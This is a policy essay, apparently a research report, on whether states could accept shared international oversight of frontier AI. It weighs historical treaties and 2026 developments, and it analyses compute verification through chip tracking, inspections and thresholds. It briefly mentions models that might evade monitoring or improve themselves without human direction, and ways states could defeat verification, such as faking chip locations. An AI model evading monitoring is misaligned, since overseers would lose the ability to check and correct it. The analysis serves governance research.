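China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. The announcements of the signing mention no duty to report training runs, submit models for testing or admit inspectors. On this evidence, the organisation is mainly a forum for development and diplomacy, and its members give up little freedom to make their own decisions. Unlike the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call, it is backed by a signed international agreement.

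The founding members' reasons are easier to infer from what China offered. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South. Many of the members build no large models and have few advanced chips, so cheap Chinese models, training and equipment would be worth more to them than safety tests. Russia and Cuba can't rely on American suppliers because they are under American sanctions. The American order in June probably helped China's argument, though China had made its proposal long before.

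China's official statements are more favourable to a common institution than America's. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies". The Chinese government could cite these principles to justify joining a UN body, or to oppose one that restricted chip exports or sent inspectors to Chinese laboratories.

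China did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call, even though the call's third demand is close to the institution China said it was willing to discuss. It has also rejected appeals to slow AI development for safety, as Mesazhi notes. China gains influence by leading an organisation it designed, and it would have to share that influence in a new one. Its support for UN governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept verification.

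### The American refusal

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. But two days later he agreed to the incident channel with China, accepting a direct exchange between two governments while refusing a body in which other countries would have a say over American companies.

The administration prefers to deal with the companies itself. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* summarises them. Each company will:

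- use internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment;
- have an internal team oversee these controls;
- have an outside party assess its safety practices;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of both.

In early December the White House said that the six companies would set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

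The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, finds that these promises go little further than what the leading companies were already doing. It thinks the most important part may be a promise to meet regularly to set standards, because companies had feared that talks about slowing development would break antitrust law. Under the accord, a company's assessors report to its own board, so foreign governments would learn what the assessors found only if the company or the administration chose to tell them.

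The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If that happened, the United States would have domestic rules that other countries could recognise, and perhaps a profession of auditors they would trust.

The wish to stay ahead of China is probably the strongest reason for the refusal. An institution that could delay American releases might reduce American companies' lead, and inspections of their laboratories might reveal how to catch up. China could also vote to delay American models while secretly continuing its own work. The last fear would be reasonable even for a government that took AI risk very seriously, unless the institution could verify what Chinese laboratories were doing.

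### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the Paris meeting but wants to develop safety standards through the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he proposed what he calls the Manchester Compact. His office says it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

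The G20 includes the two leading powers, the United States and China, as well as France, India, Japan and South Korea. A compact negotiated there would include from the start the countries missing from the Finnish–Norwegian call. But the G20 has no inspectors or court, and it works by consensus, so either leading power could refuse to sign or insist on wording that required nothing new of it.

Britain has particular reasons to work through the G20. Its AI Security Institute gives it expertise to offer, but the institute depends on access that American companies and the American government can withdraw. The G20 includes the United States, so Britain can promote oversight there without joining a bloc that excludes its main supplier. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow or failed talks could delay binding rules at home.

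The UN offers wider membership but slower decisions. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 member states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the next session will be in New York in May 2027. At the current pace of AI development, several generations of models could appear between sessions. A permanent body that could convene states at short notice, as the Finnish–Norwegian call suggests, would at least avoid that delay.

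### Do the leading powers have any reason to agree?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and the position of middle powers, argues that the leading powers have no incentive to accept an international agreement of this kind. The participation condition shows why he could be right. A leading power that joins gives up secrets and perhaps its lead, while many of the benefits go to countries that give up nothing. The table applies the condition to the main groups of countries, with entries inferred from what their governments said and did in 2026.

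| Country | What it could gain from a common institution | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning of accidents abroad; customers who trust its models | Control over when its companies release models; part of its lead |
| China | A formal say in standards; less risk from American accidents | Secrecy in laboratories with military links; the leading role it has in Shanghai |
| France | A say over models it does not build | Freedom to protect Mistral from strict rules |
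| Britain | A right of access for its testers | Goodwill in Washington, if the United States stays out |
| Smaller middle powers | Expertise, warnings and some protection against losing access | Very little, unless the United States retaliates |

One reply to Leicht is that the leading states' incentives depend on the subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for loss of control, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways for states to check each other's commitments. The United States and China would give up almost none of their lead by accepting the ban, and both would be safer if terrorists had less help. The incident channel shows that they can agree when they give up this little. But they would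 have to give up much more to accept Amodei's proposal for verification, which a strong institution would need.

At the G7 summit, Macron appealed to American commercial interests, saying nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could switch it off at any moment. An institution with agreed rules on access could make the United States a more reliable supplier, much as courts make a government's trade promises more believable. But the United States can reassure customers more easily by choosing trusted partners, so its commercial interests give it a reason to treat its allies better but only a weak reason to let them vote on its models.

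Middle powers might also create an incentive by acting together. Trager's plan for an AI standards body relies partly on pressure from countries in the chip supply chain. Pax Silica makes this pressure harder to apply because it brings Japan and South Korea, two of the most important suppliers, into an American-led group meant to keep that supply chain secure. Carney has chosen persuasion instead. In Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*, he asks the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI. He counts all four among the leading AI countries, though Canada and France have far less computing power than the other two.

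The supporters of an institution could also start without the United States and China, the leaders in AI, and offer them seats later. In the meantime, they could agree on tests, train evaluators and share incident reports. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were prepared to start without the United States, but they had plenty of factories to inspect elsewhere. An AI institution without either leader could inspect few frontier laboratories and would depend on market access to influence the rest.

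Leicht's argument is strong when applied to a body that could stop an American or Chinese training run, but too sweeping for agreements on notification or particular weapons. It also assumes that the leaders' estimate of the risk stays roughly the same. In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter adding to the public warnings about AI, but such warnings have had little visible effect on either government's willingness to accept outside authority.

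A serious AI accident might push states to accept shared oversight, as Chernobyl did. States agreed on the nuclear convention within months of that accident, partly because negotiators could build on the IAEA's voluntary guidelines. The Paris Call's common framework for evaluation and incident reports could give negotiators a similar starting point, if its signatories write it in enough detail before an accident happens.

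## What the accepted cases share and where AI differs

The table compares the main cases. The "leading state" is the one with the strongest position to lose, and its consent was usually the hardest to get.

| Case | Authority | Security motive | Economic motive | Leading state | Means of checking | Military exclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Common ownership | Prevent an atomic arms race | Slight | The United States had the only bombs | Ownership and inspection | None | Soviet Union refused |
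| Coal and steel, 1951 | Binding decisions | Keep a say over German industry | Ruhr coal, wider markets | France was losing its controls on the Ruhr | Company records and visits | None | Accepted |
| European army, 1952 | Binding decisions | Defence with German troops | Shared arms contracts | France had a large army | Licences, common budget | Mainly forces overseas | France refused |
| Euratom, 1957 | Inspection | Watch German nuclear material | Shared cost of nuclear power | France was preparing a bomb | Records and inspectors | Yes | Accepted |
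| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1968 | Inspection | Stop the bomb spreading | Civil nuclear technology | The superpowers kept their arsenals | Material accounts and inspectors | Yes, for five powers | Accepted by most states |
| Nuclear accidents, 1986 | Notification | Warning of fallout | Slight | The nuclear powers kept weapons reports voluntary | Foreign radiation monitors | Weapons | Accepted |
| Money laundering (FATF), 1989 | Peer review | Fight crime, later terrorism | Access to foreign banks | The United States was a founder | Reviews by other governments | Not relevant | Accepted |
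| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Inspection | Abolish the weapons | Access to export markets | The United States was already disarming | Declarations and inspectors | None | Accepted, with US conditions |
| Disease outbreaks, 2005 | Notification | Early warning | Fewer travel and trade losses | None | Unofficial reports | None | Accepted |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding decisions | Prevent large-scale harm | A single market | France and Germany had young AI companies | Questions and model tests | Yes | Accepted |
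| US–China AI channel, 2026 | Notification | Avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | Slight | The United States expected to keep its lead | None yet | Undecided | Agreed in principle |
| Finnish–Norwegian call, 2026 | Undecided | Control frontier AI | Access to models | The United States and China did not sign | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet negotiated |

### Conditions for acceptance

States accepted nine of these twelve arrangements, if the US–China channel counts. Three conditions recur:

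- The leading state kept every military capability it still wanted. France kept its bomb programme under Euratom, and the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.
- Staying out had become unattractive. France was about to lose its say over the Ruhr in 1950, and American chemical companies faced a loss of exports in 1997.
- Others could check the promise without learning too much, or the promise cost so little that weak checks were enough.

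Both rejected plans lacked the first two conditions. The Baruch Plan would have ended the Soviet bomb programme, and the Soviet Union could refuse it and still build a bomb. The European army would have absorbed most French troops, and France could refuse to join and still rely on NATO. Only the Baruch Plan clearly lacked the third condition, since the French parliament was not divided over inspection.

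In every case where states accepted peer review, inspection or binding decisions, they also gained an economic benefit. Equal treatment helped win over West Germany in 1950 and India in the 1990s, but the nuclear treaty shows that most states will accept unequal rules if they get enough in return.

A few hand-picked cases can't firmly establish these conditions. If someone listed twelve irrelevant features, each absent from half of all cases, on average three would be missing from both refusals by chance. The accepted cases help rule out some of these features, but they are not independent, because the same six governments negotiated three of them and later negotiators copied earlier treaties. The condition that "staying out had become unattractive" is also vague enough to fit almost any agreement after the fact.

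The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are exceptions, because both sides gave up weapons and admitted inspectors without any trade benefit. The first condition therefore has to allow for rivals that make equal cuts to large arsenals.

Comparing the same government at two dates gives better evidence. The Soviet Union refused international control in 1946 and helped write the nuclear treaty two decades later. France rejected the European army in 1954 and signed the Euratom treaty in 1957. In both cases, the later agreement let the government keep its weapons. Other things had changed too, such as Stalin's death and the prospect of a common market, but the pattern holds for two very different states.

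### Private companies hold the technology

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies lead frontier AI. Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

Shared oversight has covered private companies before. The High Authority fined steel firms, and international inspectors visit chemical plants. But the French government approved the Schuman Plan before its steelmakers could organise against it. That would be much harder with AI companies, which already negotiate with the US president. Trump called their September 2026 accord with the White House "almost like a constitution". One of the companies' leaders, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had given $25 million with his wife to a committee aligned with Trump the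 year before, as The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) reports. This shows how close the companies are to the government that would have to restrain them, though not that the donation influenced the accord.

Company promises are also a poor substitute for an agreement between states. Anthropic said in November that it would delay the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. The company's share prospectus also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But a rival government would hardly hold back its own laboratories on that basis.

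Beijing may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. In September 2026 a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on its own companies (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

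### Anyone with a copy has the capability

A stolen AI model is ready to run on suitable chips, whereas a spy who learned how a steelworks operated still had to build one. Belfield describes a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against the most capable states requires a higher level.

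A competitor can also extract some of a model's capabilities without stealing it, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Associated Press, the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China replies that Washington wants a monopoly.

Copying weakens limits on training, because a state could keep its promise not to train a model and still obtain a copy of one. It also makes inspection more dangerous for the company, because a visitor with access to model weights might leave with the finished product, rather than just a useful design as at a nuclear plant.

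### Civil and military uses share one model

Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, so an inspector can tell the two apart from a sample. No such test exists for general-purpose AI models, because a model that can find software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has warned that American models could help attackers "weaponize" such flaws against China's infrastructure. Patell and Guest note that the US defence department has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

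A military exclusion helped make Euratom and the AI Act acceptable, but it would be harder to define for AI training. If it covered only finished military systems, an army could take a model trained under shared oversight and adapt it in secret, as the AI Act already allows. If it covered the training of any model with a military customer, it would exempt most of the leading American laboratories. Negotiators would have to choose between inspecting militarily valuable models and leaving most frontier models outside the agreement.

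### A lead in AI may be worth more

Coal and reactors offered an advantage that other countries could eventually match. Some strategists think AI could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that one state could indefinitely get its way in every important field. A small lead might grow if better models speed up the development of their successors. Patell and Guest stress how speculative such a decisive advantage is, because the leading state would also have to make nuclear retaliation almost harmless to itself.

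Even a small chance of such an advantage could change a leader's decision. In the earlier invented example of the participation condition, the leader valued its AI lead at 2 and joined once it put the risk of unregulated AI above 6%. Suppose it now sees a 10% chance that the lead is worth 100. The expected value of the lead rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. With everything else unchanged, the leader would join only if it put the unregulated risk above 15.8%.

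Followers who hold the same belief could join an agreement out of fear or, at worst, attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. So a very valuable lead makes agreement more useful as well as harder to reach.

### Capabilities change faster than treaties

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Diplomacy has not sped up in the same way. Asia Society expects the United States and China to need at least one to two years to build a set of technical and political channels, and does not expect a single arms control treaty. One reason is that China has many agencies with an interest in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

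The nuclear accident convention shows that states can agree quickly, but it covered radioactive releases, which were the same thing in 1990 as in 1986. An AI agreement that defined dangerous models by a fixed list of abilities or a fixed amount of computing could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

### How inspectors could check training

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued in September 2026 that a deal with China differs from Cold War arms control because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Existing laws do little to solve the verification problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures that developers report. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations scientific advisory board, concludes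 that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

**Chip accounting** would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller owners, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI knew less about where the chips were, and had located facilities housing only 15% of them.

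A chip could help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the main weakness of this method is that each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and someone who extracts the key can fake the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a lower-tech option, which is to ask owners at short notice to return particular chips. A smuggler who had passed the chips on could not return them.

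Chip accounting can still miss diverted chips. In November 2026 journalists learned from loan documents that a Shanghai data centre had an Nvidia rack with 72 chips that are illegal to ship to China without an American licence. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that the rack weighs more than 1,500 kg and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said such systems were too big to smuggle. How it got there remains unclear. Companies can also rent chips abroad, and a register of chip locations alone would not show who is using them. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a new American rule that makes overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries identify who is using their chips.

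Data-centre inspection could begin almost immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and return to check that none had been removed. They can do this only at sites they know about, so other methods are needed to find the rest.

The table shows how the visible signs fade as a data centre gets smaller. It gives size in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of that speed in training.

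| Number of H100s | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If a government hid its chips, outsiders could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 of them. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

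**Checks on workloads** would establish what known chips are doing. One method records a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, along with the time. The operator must later show that its declared jobs match the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this approach so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The method depends on covering every connection, and presumably also any disks carried out by hand.

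Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared job on computers that both sides trust, then add up the chip time that remains unexplained. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 6.5 million, the other 700,000 are enough for about 10²⁴ operations. That is too little to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations in one month, but enough if the run is spread over ten such months.

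Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. This limit can't rule out smaller training runs within a group.

Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, an error rate of 5% would produce about 500 false alarms in 10,000 innocent jobs. Secure meters built into chips might be more reliable, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread.

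### Can anyone verify a deal with China?

Sacks is right about some violations. Nobody can currently rule out a hidden cluster large enough for a serious training run, and the best checks on workloads are unproven against a determined government. But he goes too far if he means every commitment, because inspectors with access to declared data centres could already count chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The larger obstacle is that neither the United States nor China has offered such access.

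Deterrence also does not require certain detection. In the earlier example of nuclear inspection, a 60% chance was enough. Two independent methods that each detect 40% of violations would together detect 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks for this reason, from chip security features to interviews and intelligence. The layers help less if they share a weakness. Every check that begins with a declaration would miss a hidden data centre, so whistleblowers and intelligence would still matter.

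Researchers from the US and China have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares checks based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and finds that they vary in maturity. What states promise matters as much as how it is checked, because it is easier to verify that a declared model took certain tests than that no dangerous model exists anywhere.

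### Why compute thresholds weaken

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to more computing power.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Others have wanted to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower number would cover more and more models as training runs grew. Both concerns are reasonable, because a fixed number can cover too many ordinary models and still miss an efficient dangerous one.

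Falling costs add to the problem. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These figures are for running a model. The cost of training the newest models has instead risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

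Once someone has developed a dangerous AI ability, low running costs let more people use it. These costs fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% after two years. States would therefore have the least time to react just after a model crossed a threshold.

Reductions in the computing needed for training would undermine verification more directly. Suppose the computing needed for some dangerous ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could then train it in one month instead of ten. To keep covering that ability, states would have to lower the threshold towards clusters too small for satellites to see. Existing proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest, the draft treaty by Scher,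 Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would be possible only with chip tracking.

According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a model's pretraining loss, or error in predicting text, is a good basis for limits because it has tracked progress since GPT-3.5. But Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index with almost the same loss. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine capability tests with outside auditors based at the company, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. These measures would be harder to evade than a limit based on a single number, but they require far more access to the company.

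### Where AI is easier to oversee

AI chips have a narrower supply chain than nuclear equipment. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear item, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines for them, and three companies make the special memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone could hide them.

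Rapid growth in the supply of computing also helps. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. If that growth continued and inspectors registered every new chip, unregistered older chips would make up 20% of capacity after one year and 4% after two. The older chips could still train a dangerous model if training one came to require less computing, but a state relying on them would fall further behind the frontier.

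Oversight is also easier because there are few leading developers. A common body could start with a handful of laboratories, whereas the chemical weapons inspectors had thousands of plants to consider. But most of these laboratories and chip suppliers are in the United States or allied countries, so China might see a chip register as another form of export control. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may also spread to more companies before secure meters are ready.

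### A way out

A state that might regret an agreement will want to know how it can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none sets a specific test for when its work is done. Most only let an unhappy member withdraw. The paper proposes a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

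In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the remaining members would have some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. The paper recommends this exit only because some capable states are expected to stay outside, and it favours an agreement without the exit if every capable state joins.

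Each test for ending the limit has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could stockpile chips while they waited. Expert agreement on safety would be more informative, but governments may not accept the experts' judgement. A period without accidents might be due only to the limit, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident.

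Past withdrawals suggest that leaving a treaty can be disruptive even when the treaty allows it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A short term still seems better suited to AI than the fifty years of the coal and steel treaty, because governments would be reluctant to accept a long one when they can't predict what AI will do in five years.

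### Showing restraint

An agreement might also fail because followers fear what the leader will do with its advantage. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make promises that it would lose a lot by breaking, or take steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest want to protect the United States from a preventive war, so these measures do not require it to stop developing AI.

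A country may break a public promise once it has become much more powerful, because the penalty for doing so may then look small. If dominance is worth 50 and the penalty is 5, a government that wanted to dominate would make the promise and later break it. The country's leaders may also change, or their ambitions may grow with their power.

Patell and Guest reply that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. Because rivals do not know whether AI can bring decisive power, whether the United States will gain that power first, or whether it would use that power against them, some reassurance might be enough to stop them from taking the enormous risk of war. This is plausible for preventing an attack, but a promise of restraint would do less to persuade China to limit its own training. Shared inspection would be more useful for that because it would show what the United States was building.

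In 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to inspectors, which made inspection easier for other countries to accept. This is a partial precedent for AI. If the United States offered to let outside inspectors into its commercial AI laboratories first, that might similarly answer the Chinese demand that Washington apply safety rules to its own companies.

### What the theories predict for AI

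The accounts of European integration lead to different expectations. The table extends them to AI, which most of them were not designed to explain.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas | Incident reporting and joint tests spread into inspection as companies and officials find separate national rules awkward | A common body works well for years, conflicting rules cause complaints, and nobody asks it to do more |
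| Milward | Governments pool AI oversight where their own economic plans depend on foreign models | Countries with a secure supply of their own join as readily as dependent ones |
| Moravcsik | The American position follows the interests of its AI companies and their customers | Washington accepts binding inspection against the united opposition of these companies |
| Rosato | Middle powers unite only if they fear for their survival and cannot rely on an ally; the United States and China keep separate control | The two powers accept a common authority without a stronger state threatening both |
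| Parsons | The outcome depends on whether leaders who believe in a common institution control the agenda | Leaders with opposite ideas, facing similar pressures, adopt the same policy |
| Hooghe and Marks | Sharing authority becomes harder once parties make AI a question of national identity | AI dominates an election as a question of sovereignty, and the winners hand over more authority |
| Genschel and Jachtenfuchs | States share oversight of commercial AI and keep military AI national | A leading state opens its military models to common inspectors |

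Some of these observations could be ambiguous. A common authority over American and Chinese AI would contradict Rosato's theory only if the common enemy in that theory has to be a state. If a supporter counted uncontrolled AI as the enemy, almost any agreement on AI safety would fit the theory.

Public concern could also work for or against shared oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Standard. That could help a politician who supports oversight, but people who want slower development may not want foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

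The clearest test between Moravcsik's and Parsons's theories would come if the main American AI companies began to lobby for international certification, as the chemical manufacturers did for their treaty, while the president still opposed it. Moravcsik's theory implies that the government would eventually move towards the companies' position. Under Parsons's theory, the president could hold out, and policy would change only when someone with different ideas took office.
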